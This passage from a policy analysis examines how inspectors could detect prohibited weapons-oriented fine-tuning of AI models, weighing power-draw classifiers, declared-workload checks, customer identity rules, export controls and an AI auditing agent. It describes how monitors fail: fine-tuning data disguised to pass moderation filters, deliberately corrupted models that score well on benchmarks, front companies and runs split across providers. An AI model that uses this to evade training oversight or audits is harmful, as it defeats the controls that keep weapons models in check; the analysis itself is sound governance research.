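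Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with the number and type of chips, to exclude computers that couldn't support a large training run. This is a sensible way to save inspectors' time when they are looking for large runs, but it excludes many of the computers that can do fine-tuning, including the consumer graphics card that can train an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model. The type of chip mostly indicates how large a model someone can train and how fast. It is little guide to the model's purpose, since an H100 is equally suitable for training a customer-support bot and a detector of armoured vehicles.

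Hidden chips are also much harder to find when a violation needs only a few. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and concludes that searching for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to become intractable as the amount of hardware needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s.

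Electricity records could be used to find smaller ones. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. If they had their own meter, they would stand out because they would run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. There is a good precedent in British Columbia, where the electricity company BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis farms that were stealing power, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

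The load from fine-tuning is usually lawful, unlike the cannabis farms' hidden load, which was itself an offence. Parshall says that his method addresses whether someone has declared all their chips, and he leaves what the chips are doing to other inspections. A single H100 would be hard to find even by this method, because at the same rate it would draw about 1.6 kilowatts, only slightly more than the average American household.

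A cloud provider can easily misjudge how long a run lasted, because its records show how long a customer rented the chips, whatever the customer did with them. Even an exact duration means little without the number of chips. Long runs also aren't especially suspicious. The virus-protein runs took up to 20 hours because the models and datasets were fairly large, and many lawful fine-tunes take as long for the same reason.

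### Recognising training from outside the chip

Workload classification means identifying what kind of computation a chip is doing. Unlike inference, training sends an error signal back through the network (the backward pass) and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip draws noticeably less power during this step. A suitable sensor can detect this pattern without access to the data.

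In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw. Researchers have since published several relevant experiments.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work using readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was a random forest, a standard type that combines the votes of many decision trees.

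The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training runs and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. This is a strong result for signals that cost almost nothing to collect. On undisguised work, it made no errors on new runs from chip types in its training data. But the test had only 537 runs that weren't training, so by the rule of three, even no false positives among them would leave open a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

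More than 60% of the runs in the experiment were training, but ordinary fine-tuning takes up a minute share of chip time worldwide. Ten million small runs a year need about 3.3 million chip-hours. If half of the assumed world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents did no training, and the classifier mislabelled 3.06% of that time, it would falsely flag 2.7 billion chip-hours a year as training, about 800 times the total for fine-tuning. The error rate on real customers' work could be much lower or higher than 3.06%, but picking out fine-tuning from everything else chips do is already a severe base-rate problem.

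In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power from outside the chip, so that an inspector wouldn't have to trust readings that the operator's software could falsify. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, another data-centre chip, and recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each. These covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't learned from. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

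This experiment is especially relevant to monitoring fine-tuning because all 510 training traces came from further training of existing models. They were split equally among full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a variant of full fine-tuning that updates the weights less often. One of the models was gpt-oss-20b, the base of EdgeRunner, so the method can probably recognise a run like the ones that produced EdgeRunner as training. But it would be just as likely to recognise a run that taught the same model to write marketing copy, because both would have the same forward passes, backward passes and updates.

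A power meter for a whole building would usually miss small runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and looked for the pattern in power draw that a large training run repeats about once a second, as many chips compute together and then exchange results. Their method detected at least 96% of such runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The simulated building contained four small fine-tuning runs whether or not the large run was present, so fine-tuning was part of the background. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted fine-tuning could set off the detector, as could lawful inference that repeats regularly, such as bulk testing of a model.

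Deliberate disguise generally lowers detection, so results from cooperative operators are close to the best that a monitor could expect.

### Checking chips against declared work

A monitor could learn to recognize approved work, rather than prohibited work, and investigate everything else. Scher and Thiergart proposed a version in which an inspector reviews the code on a chip while recording its power draw, then returns later to check that the power draw still matches.

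*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson fitted the check only to recordings of declared work: generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. It raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive five-second windows looked unlike those recordings. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson inserted between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. During 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm.

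That rate works out at about 2.7 alarms per chip per day. A million chips would produce 2.7 million alarms a day. This is about a billion a year, or a hundred for every fine-tuning run in the illustrative case. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 17,000 people working eight hours every day. A million chips is about a twentieth of the world's stock, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million AI chips, citing the research organisation Epoch AI.

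This extrapolation rests on one alarm on one chip, which is weak evidence. If alarms occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about 40 times lower than the observed rate to more than 5 times higher. For a million chips, that means between 70,000 and 15 million alarms a day.

This range only allows for chance. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the alarm happened during that idle time. It generated text for only 28 minutes, with no alarms, so Kimpson could only put the alarm rate for that work below 6.3 an hour. A million real chips would be running many different models under changing loads, and an ordinary software update could set off thousands of alarms at once. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

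A finished system might also raise fewer alarms, because its designers could record approved work for much longer and require more evidence before raising an alarm. In Kimpson's tests, the check still detected all 188 episodes when all five windows had to look unfamiliar. The 2.7 million figure is therefore better read as an illustration of how a rate that seems negligible on one chip can be unmanageable on a million than as a forecast.

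A larger difficulty is that an alarm shows only that a chip has done something undeclared, which may be lawful. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the check was in alarm 99.8% of the time. When he left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged every window of it, although prompt reading is a routine part of running a language model. A cloud customer who tried a new program, switched to a different kind of model or rendered a video could cause an alarm in the same way. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which lead to an investigation but don't imply a violation.

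This could still work well in a data centre that has declared it will only do inference, because any fine-tuning there would break the declaration. But almost all fine-tuning is lawful, so an agreement would have to let most data centres declare it as permitted work. The inspector would then add recordings of fine-tuning to the reference, and the check would learn to accept it. Kimpson found that once training made up 7% of the windows the check learned from, the check flagged no part of a separate full fine-tuning run.

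Declaring each run separately wouldn't restore the check's ability to find prohibited fine-tuning. The operator might declare a LoRA run with a particular base model and batch size, and the check might confirm that the chip was doing something very similar. But the power draw would probably look the same if the operator used a different training file of the same format and length. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect high-level chip measurements to be of little use for verifying what data went into a model.

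### The base model

The base model indicates a run's purpose more clearly than anything else considered here. Someone who fine-tunes the DNA model Evo 2 is almost certainly working on biology, and someone who fine-tunes an object detector wants to find things in images. A hosted fine-tuning service always knows the base model, but a company that only rents out chips normally doesn't.

A provider might be able to infer the model from the chip's behaviour. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that identified which family of models a chip was running during inference, with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its detailed measurements made inference take 13 to 54 times as long. If WAVE could be adapted to training with the same slowdown, a twenty-minute fine-tune would take between 4 and 18 hours, which no customer would accept. It would also presumably identify a model by the shape of its network,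 which fine-tuning doesn't change, so it couldn't distinguish an original Qwen model from a derivative already trained on weapons data.

For language models, even knowing the base model for certain is only modestly useful. Airbnb and the Chinese military both want Qwen models, and EdgeRunner started from a model that thousands of other people have fine-tuned.

### Likelihood ratios for a weapons purpose

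A signal can identify training very well without helping to identify weapons-oriented training. Rahman and Tajdari's likelihood ratio of 32 is for distinguishing training from other kinds of work. Every fine-tuning run is training, so their classifier would flag about 98.9% of both prohibited and lawful runs. Its likelihood ratio for distinguishing prohibited runs from lawful ones is therefore about 1.

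Nobody has measured these two shares for the other signals, so the table uses guesses that are fairly generous to the selectors. One is that weapons developers tend to do larger runs, on more chips, than the average fine-tuner. Another is that half of the prohibited runs under a ban on military use start from DeepSeek's models, which account for about 1.8% of derivatives of models from the twenty most-used developers. For a ban on biological and chemical weapons, the guess is that 90% of prohibited runs start from a specialised biological or chemical model, as do the 180,000 lawful runs in those fields estimated earlier. Every row uses the illustrative total of 10 million runs, of which 100 are prohibited.

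| What the selector picks | Lawful runs picked | Prohibited runs picked | Likelihood ratio | Flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings that look like training | 98.9% | 98.9% | 1 | 100,000 |
| Runs larger than the median lawful run | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 62,500 |
| Runs on eight or more data-centre chips | 10% | 30% | 3 | 33,000 |
| DeepSeek base models (ban on military use) | 1.8% | 50% | 28 | 3,600 |
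| Biological or chemical base models (ban on those weapons) | 1.8% | 90% | 50 | 2,000 |

Only the base model has a ratio much above 1, and that ratio is still more than 200 times too low for one flag in ten to be true. The DeepSeek figure is also uncertain because it depends on a guess about which models military developers prefer, and Chinese military buyers have already asked for Qwen and GLM models.

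The biological figure is better justified, since a specialised model is often the best tool for working with proteins or DNA. But a selector with that rule would flag every university group and drug company that fine-tunes such a model, and the remaining signals would do little to distinguish between them. Size could even be misleading, since the lawful GenSLM run used far more viral data than the run that partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities.

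Combining signals would still leave almost all flags false. If prohibited biological runs were also three times as likely as lawful biological runs to use eight or more chips, the combined ratio would be 150, and about one flag in 670 would be true. There is little reason to expect even a threefold difference, because the most expensive virus-protein fine-tune needed only one chip.

The base-model selector would also miss most prohibited runs unless monitors could see which base model was used in every run. The central estimate is that about 24% of fine-tuning happens on hosted services. If the same share of prohibited runs happened there, checking only those services would catch about 22 of them instead of 90. False flags would fall in proportion, to around 43,000, so precision would stay at about one in 2,000.

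A researcher could fairly easily test whether power draw contains any information about purpose by fine-tuning the same model on aerial photographs of tanks and then of tractors, with the same number and size of images, and seeing whether a classifier could tell the power traces apart. None of the three experiments on real chips did this. For most models, a classifier probably couldn't tell them apart, because the chip performs the same sequence of operations whatever the pictures show.

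Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, so the pattern of activity depends partly on the text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from this pattern. A monitor who could do the same to a training run would learn a good deal about its purpose. But the monitor would in effect be reading the training data, and companies would object to that for the same reasons they object to opening the file.

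## Selecting runs by customer and declared purpose

A customer's identity sometimes indicates whether a model is being trained on pictures of tanks or pictures of tractors, which a power trace probably can't show. Companies that rent out chips know who pays them, so they can check identity as easily for a twenty-minute run as for a three-month one, without opening any files. The check's usefulness depends on how reliably identity indicates purpose, and on how many fine-tuners never use a provider.

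### How an identity check works

The US Department of Commerce (2024) described the procedure in detail in a proposed rule for American cloud providers. The rule was aimed mainly at foreign hackers, but a check for weapons developers would follow much the same steps.

When someone applies for an account, the provider collects their name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses they use the account from. If the customer is a company, the provider collects the same details about its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. The provider then determines whether any of these people are foreign. If so, it verifies their identities using documents or other evidence and checks them against government lists of known malicious cyber actors. If it can't verify someone, it can refuse the account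 or monitor the account more closely while trying again. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account closes or was last used, and tells the Department each year how often verification failed.

Under the proposal, a provider would also have to file a report when it knew that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A provider also counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that this was happening, so it couldn't avoid the duty by not checking. The proposal defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but the Department left the technical conditions for a reportable model until later. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind this reporting duty in January 2025.

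The Department's minimum list doesn't include what the customer wants the chips for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such checks as including the customer's stated purpose and key personnel, and a monitor looking for weapons work would want both.

The Department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 providers would have to comply. The low figure is a core group of American cloud companies, and the high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. The Department expected each provider to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, which makes between 2,000 and 1.8 million checks in total. The low total is based on only 20 providers needing a new programme. Each check would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. The Department was very unsure how large the job would be, and its estimates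 of the total cost ranged from about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year.

Heim and colleagues want providers to do more to keep records, verify identities and turn people away on a government's behalf, much as airlines and banks already do. They would extend the checks to domestic customers, but only those using computation on the scale of frontier models. A regime for fine-tuning would have to drop that threshold and check nearly every customer.

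### The US rule on remote access to chips

For many years, American export law hardly applied to rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that could not be shipped to China without a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

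The government began to introduce customer checks in narrower ways. Officials apply them case by case or through deals with particular countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also describe the buyer's procedures to BIS and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In May, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

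A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, and it counts linked data centres as one. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote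 access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

To comply with the rule, large data centres must know who ultimately owns their customers, so they can't avoid identity checks. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership.

But "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could complete 20 million twenty-minute runs in a year, twice the illustrative total for the whole world. The rule is a reasonable attempt to limit the training of advanced models, but a single data centre below the threshold could run every prohibited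 fine-tune in the world.

### What identity reveals about purpose

The November rule selects customers by nationality, which is a weak guide to purpose. If companies with Chinese parents do a fifth of all lawful fine-tuning, flagging them all would give a likelihood ratio of at most 5, even if every prohibited run were theirs. Selecting by nationality would also miss prohibited work by Americans. EdgeRunner's developer is American, so neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule would require anyone to verify its identity.

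More specific facts about a customer can be far more informative. An army research institute is much more likely than a hotel chain to be training a targeting model. But a monitor can infer very little from the names of the thousands of organisations in between. A provider might verify the identity, owners and credit card of a small mapping company in Singapore and still not know whether it maps rice fields or air bases. A company that maps both probably uses the same account for all its work.

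### Counting organisations instead of runs

Knowing who its customers are also lets a monitor count organisations instead of runs. Suppose the 10 million runs in the illustrative case come from 200,000 organisations, and ten of these do all 100 prohibited runs. The base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 20,000 organisations. A selector that flags 90% of the prohibited organisations and 1% of the lawful ones would flag nine of the ten prohibited organisations and about 2,000 lawful ones. About one flag in 220 would be correct, compared with one in 1,100 when the same error rates apply to runs.

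This improvement requires an error rate of 1% per organisation, which is much harder to achieve than 1% per run. If a selector wrongly flags 1% of lawful runs at random, a lawful organisation with 50 runs has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. Around 79,000 lawful organisations would be flagged, and only one flagged organisation in 7,900 would be doing prohibited work.

The monitor could instead act only when an organisation has five flagged runs. The prohibited organisations do ten prohibited runs each, so with a 90% detection rate nearly all of them would reach five. Only about 29 lawful organisations would reach five by chance, so one flagged organisation in four would be doing prohibited work. This assumes that false flags fall at random, which is very unlikely because of look-alikes. Suppose the 100,000 look-alike runs belong to 2,000 organisations, such as drone companies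 and virus laboratories, and the selector flags a fifth of those runs. Then about 1,960 of these organisations would reach five flags, and only one flagged organisation in 200 would be doing prohibited work.

Someone also has to know which runs belong to the same organisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer can divide its work between providers or countries. An organisation that spread its ten prohibited runs across ten providers would never reach five flags with any one of them, so the providers would have to pool their records.

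### A list of defence-linked customers

Checking customers against a list of organisations with military links could raise the base rate much further. As a precedent, BIS's criteria for approving data-centre operators abroad required an operator, its parent companies and its subsidiaries to have no ties to military end users. A monitor would look for the same ties among customers, but would examine those customers more closely rather than refuse them service.

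Suppose the list has 4,000 names and includes eight of the ten prohibited organisations. CSET's records of Chinese military AI contracts alone name 1,560 organisations, so 4,000 is not many for the whole world. The table shows the effect on the base rate.

| What the monitor checks | Number | Prohibited | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every organisation | 200,000 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
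| The list, if it includes eight of the ten | 4,000 | 8 | 1 in 500 |
| The list, if it includes two of the ten | 4,000 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

With eight of the ten on the list, a further selector with 90% detection and 1% false positives would produce about 40 false flags and seven true ones. That would meet the target of one true flag in ten without inspecting content. However, the lawful work of organisations on this list resembles weapons work. If the selector wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, there would be about 800 false flags, and one flag in 110 would be true.

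The list would also miss several kinds of organisation, including new suppliers. In the same Chinese records, 55% of awards went to organisations that had not appeared in the records before. If someone had started a list from scratch at the beginning of 2023 and added every winner immediately, more than half of the awards would still have gone to organisations not yet on it. Earlier records would have helped, but many suppliers would still have been new.

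Universities are difficult to list because one name covers hundreds of laboratories. Even at the North University of China, which has links to the weapons industry, most fine-tuning may well be ordinary research. Listing a whole university produces many false alarms, but leaving it off exempts any military work it does. Listing individual laboratories would be better, but the university might have one account for all of them, and its staff can collaborate with anyone.

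A customer can use a front company to keep its own name off such lists. Five partners who each own 20% of a company would all fall below the 25% ownership threshold in the Commerce proposal, though the provider would still have to identify anyone with substantial control. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, of passing some of them to China. If it is hard to find out who is behind purchases that large, it will be harder to find out who is behind an account that rents one chip for an afternoon.

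An identity check also doesn't work on anyone who owns their chips, because there is no provider to carry it out. If half of the eight listed organisations trained on their own machines, the monitor could find only four of the original ten.

### Declared purpose

A monitor could also ask every customer to declare what a run is for. The customer might name the base model, describe the training data and the objective, and say who will use the result.

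Filling in a declaration is a small nuisance for an honest user. At five minutes per run, it would make a twenty-minute job a quarter longer, and 10 million declarations would take about 830,000 hours a year, equivalent to 490 full-time staff. If each organisation instead spent an hour on one declaration a year, the total would be 200,000 hours, but the declarations would have to be much vaguer. An AI agent that launches runs overnight could fill in a form for each one with almost no work for the user, but the user might not know what it had declared.

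Someone training a model to find armoured vehicles can declare its purpose as "agricultural machinery" in the same five minutes it takes an honest user to fill in the declaration. If every lawful user declares a lawful purpose and so do 95% of prohibited ones, a lawful declaration lowers the odds that a run is prohibited only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 105,000. The other 5% would have to admit to a violation, and a monitoring regime can't rely on many people doing that.

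A declaration separates the two groups only if lying leaves a customer worse off than telling the truth, so somebody has to check declarations. A rational liar compares the value of the prohibited model with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the model is worth $1 million to them and the penalty is $20 million, the expected penalty exceeds the model's value when that chance is above 5%. Inspecting declarations at random could raise it that high. Penalties are much less likely to deter a government, which might value a weapon at billions of dollars and never pay a fine.

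The declaration still gives an inspector something definite to check. They can check whether the base model is the declared one and whether the images really show farm machinery, rather than having to work out the purpose of an unfamiliar file. The customer could also record a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the training file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it would stop the customer from substituting a more innocent file after an inspector asks to see the original. It wouldn't prove that the customer had used that file for training.

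A false declaration can also be an offence in itself, and may be easier to prove than an intention to build a weapon. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that states could presume it indicated a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Declarations are less helpful when the purpose changes later. A coastguard could truthfully declare that it is training a model to find illegal fishing boats, use training data that matches the declaration, and then give the model to the navy.

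Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Declarations help only with the first task.

### When the suspected violator is a state

Everything so far assumes that the provider wants to know who its customer is. A government breaking the agreement may own the provider or be able to give it orders. It also issues passports and runs the company register, so it could give a military laboratory a civilian name, real documents and a plausible declaration, and the laboratory would pass every step of the identity check.

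In that case the selector could be worse than useless. Suppose the ten prohibited organisations all work for governments that protect them in this way. The list of 4,000 would contain none of them, while lawful defence suppliers in more open countries would still set off false alarms. Foreign inspectors would see well-run identity checks that never found a violation, just as they would if nobody were violating the agreement.

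Records that the suspect doesn't control are more useful. If a military laboratory rents chips abroad, the provider has its own record of the account. The American rule takes advantage of this by placing the duty on exporters and data centres outside China. But fine-tuning needs so little hardware that a government with any data centres of its own has no reason to rent abroad.

Baker and colleagues design verification for states determined to conceal violations, and three of their six layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They say it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. They have large projects in mind, but a fine-tuning run might involve only five people. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance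 that anyone does is about 0.5%.

Turning the result into a usable weapon takes many more people, including those who collect the data, test the model, fit it to a drone and train soldiers to use it. With 500 people and the same assumption, the chance that someone reports it rises to 39%. Human sources are therefore much more promising for a targeting system that an army wants to deploy than for a biological model that a few scientists use in one laboratory. The chance would be far lower where whistleblowers expect to go to prison, so Baker and colleagues also consider how to protect them from their own governments.

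### Objections and replies

Selecting customers by nationality is openly discriminatory and unlikely to survive in an agreement that both sides have to sign. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures a day after BIS released the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A regime could instead check everyone, domestic customers included, and list organisations for what they do rather than where they are. This would be fairer, but not completely fair, because China publishes many of its military contracts, so its suppliers would be easy to list, while a more secretive country's suppliers would hardly appear. Baker and colleagues suggest a better long-term response, in which reliable checks on how people use chips could replace export bans that also block harmless work.

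Academics have reason to worry about the burden of checks, since one paper can involve 50 runs and a laboratory may have students from a dozen countries. Checking each organisation instead of each run would remove most of the cost. At the Commerce Department's $39 a check, checking 200,000 organisations once would cost about $8 million, compared with $390 million for checking 10 million runs. The Department also proposed exemptions for certain providers and types of account. However, checking only the organisation would require a university to vouch for all its researchers, and a cautious one might respond by restricting foreign students' access to its chips.

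The privacy objection came mainly from industry. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about how the Commerce proposal would affect people who value the privacy and security of their personal and commercial information. The Department had already dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers as too burdensome, and it would have limited access to the records to staff who needed them. These precautions are sensible when records stay with each provider, but counting an organisation's runs across providers would need a shared database of who is training models and how often. That would be more intrusive, and both competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would want access to it.

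Another critic, the think tank ITIF, agreed with the Department's goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some companies told the Department that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues accept that unless many countries adopt their own scheme, AI work will move to those that don't. Fine-tuners can avoid the checks more easily than frontier developers, because they can buy a graphics card instead of renting computing power, while only a limited number of data centres could handle a frontier model.

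## What content inspection adds

Content inspection is a far more direct way to examine a run's purpose than a power reading, a list of customers or a declaration, so it is the standard for judging other selectors. A monitor can run an automatic filter over the training examples, test the finished model, or have an AI agent do both and write a report.

### Filtering the training data

An automatic filter is a classifier that scores each training example for harmful content. A hosted service can run one before training starts, at very little cost. Egler and colleagues, whose study of auditing agents provides evidence on all three kinds of inspection, tried OpenAI's moderation filter on the data behind eight harmful fine-tunes. It flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset for training helpful assistants. One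 of the flagged examples was a passage musing about death.

The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing attacks that such filters miss. Customers who expect a filter can make harmful training data look harmless, so passing it is weak evidence that their data is safe. A filter should do much better against customers who hide nothing, but a monitor would need one built for the purpose, because moderation filters look for things like threats and abuse, and a labelled photograph of an armoured vehicle contains neither.

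### Testing the finished model

Another approach is to ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions and compare their answers. Egler and colleagues used a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and measured how many each model answered harmfully.

Testing a model with standard questions can easily miss deliberate corruption. In one audit, a deliberately corrupted model gave harmful answers to 4.33% of the requests, slightly fewer than its base model. In another, a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, gave harmful answers to 7.33%. Ranking the two models by these scores would have led an investigator to the Alpaca model first.

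A monitor looking for weapons work would test for abilities instead. Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test, measuring how far fine-tuning restored a protein model's performance on viruses. A test like theirs could show that fine-tuning had added a worrying ability, but a vaccine laboratory's model would show the same gain. The monitor also has to run the model, which means getting it from the owner if the fine-tuning was private.

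### An agent that does both

Egler and colleagues gave these tools to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read training examples, question both models, run the benchmark, request a summary of the whole dataset and run code. It chose which of these to do and in what order, then wrote a report with a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a fine-tune as flagged if its score reached a chosen threshold.

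They tested the agent on 13 fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models, all made through the hosted service that OpenAI is now closing. Eight reproduced attacks from the research literature and five were harmless. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. With all the tools, it detected 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-positive rate. In the table, "tailored" benchmarks are those the agent adapted to what it had seen in the training data.

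| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, dataset summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
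| Data, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten pooled audits (data and questions) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Access to the training data was the agent's most useful single tool. Without the data, questioning the models was nearly useless because the agent didn't know what to ask. A monitor that can only query a finished model would likely have the same problem.

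The 1% column is less reliable than it looks. Adding a dataset summary to the tailored benchmark apparently cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run code then raised it to 56.2%. The tools can't plausibly matter that much. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm, so one or two unusually high scores determine the threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection with the same three sets of tools differs by less than three percentage points. The 56.2% is also the best of nine results, so it probably overstates detection a little.

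Pooling ten audits of each fine-tune detected 49.4% of the harmful ones with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. Ten agents audited the same fine-tune separately, and an eleventh read their assessments, investigated further and gave the final score. Audits of the same model vary, and pooling stops one unusual result from raising an alarm. Pooling helps much less when something in the data misleads all ten agents in the same way.

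### What an audit costs

An audit that used only the training data and questions took about 24 steps over several minutes and cost about $1. The fine-tunes in the study cost $120 each on average, so the audit added less than 1% to that cost. Audits with more tools took longer and cost more, but Egler and colleagues give no figure for the setup that reached 56.2%.

Even a $1 audit is expensive relative to a small run on rented chips. At $4 an hour for an H100, a twenty-minute run costs about $1.30, so a basic audit would nearly double the price. Ten pooled audits and the eleventh agent's work would cost at least $11, about eight times as much as the run. Auditing all 10 million runs in the illustrative case would cost $10 million with single audits and at least $110 million with pooled ones. A group of governments could afford this, but it would be odd for checking most runs to cost more than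 doing them.

### Applying the results to 10 million runs

In the illustrative case, an audit that performed as it did in the study would produce about 56 true flags and 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 1,800 would be true. The audit's likelihood ratio is 56, hardly better than the estimated 50 for flagging every run that starts from a biological or chemical base model, a rule that requires no access to the data.

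The audit's ratio could be far higher or lower, because the 1% rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from 2,500 to 545,000 false flags. But they covered only five harmless fine-tunes, so they weren't independent. Even if a monitor wrongly flagged none of five randomly chosen lawful runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%. The researchers also used the same audits to set the threshold, so the 1% partly reflects their choice of threshold.

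The pooled result is more promising but equally uncertain. It would give 49 true flags, so at least one flag in ten would be true if there were no more than about 440 false ones. By the rule of three, showing that the false-positive rate is low enough would require auditing about 67,000 unrelated lawful fine-tunes without a false alarm. At $11 each, the audits would cost about $740,000, which is modest for settling the question.

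### The harmless datasets that scored high

The agent tended to rate three of the five harmless fine-tunes as suspicious. One was trained on ProteinLMBench, ordinary biology data that teaches a model to link protein sequences to diseases. It received high scores mainly because the agent judged that the model was giving out false medical information. In one audit, the fine-tuned model also answered questions about using proteins as weapons that its base model had refused, and the agent gave it 6 out of 10.

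Another dataset consisted of text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The resulting model sometimes responded to dangerous requests in Kashmiri instead of refusing, though mostly with gibberish. The third taught a model to write insecure code for security courses. The agent found that the model also wrote insecure code when nobody had asked for it. One audit gave it a score of 6.

Some of these scores were arguably correct. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and a capable auditor will notice. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model, so better tools can increase both detection and false alarms. An accidental weakness may be reason enough for a company to refuse to host a model, but flagging it under an international agreement would be a false alarm.

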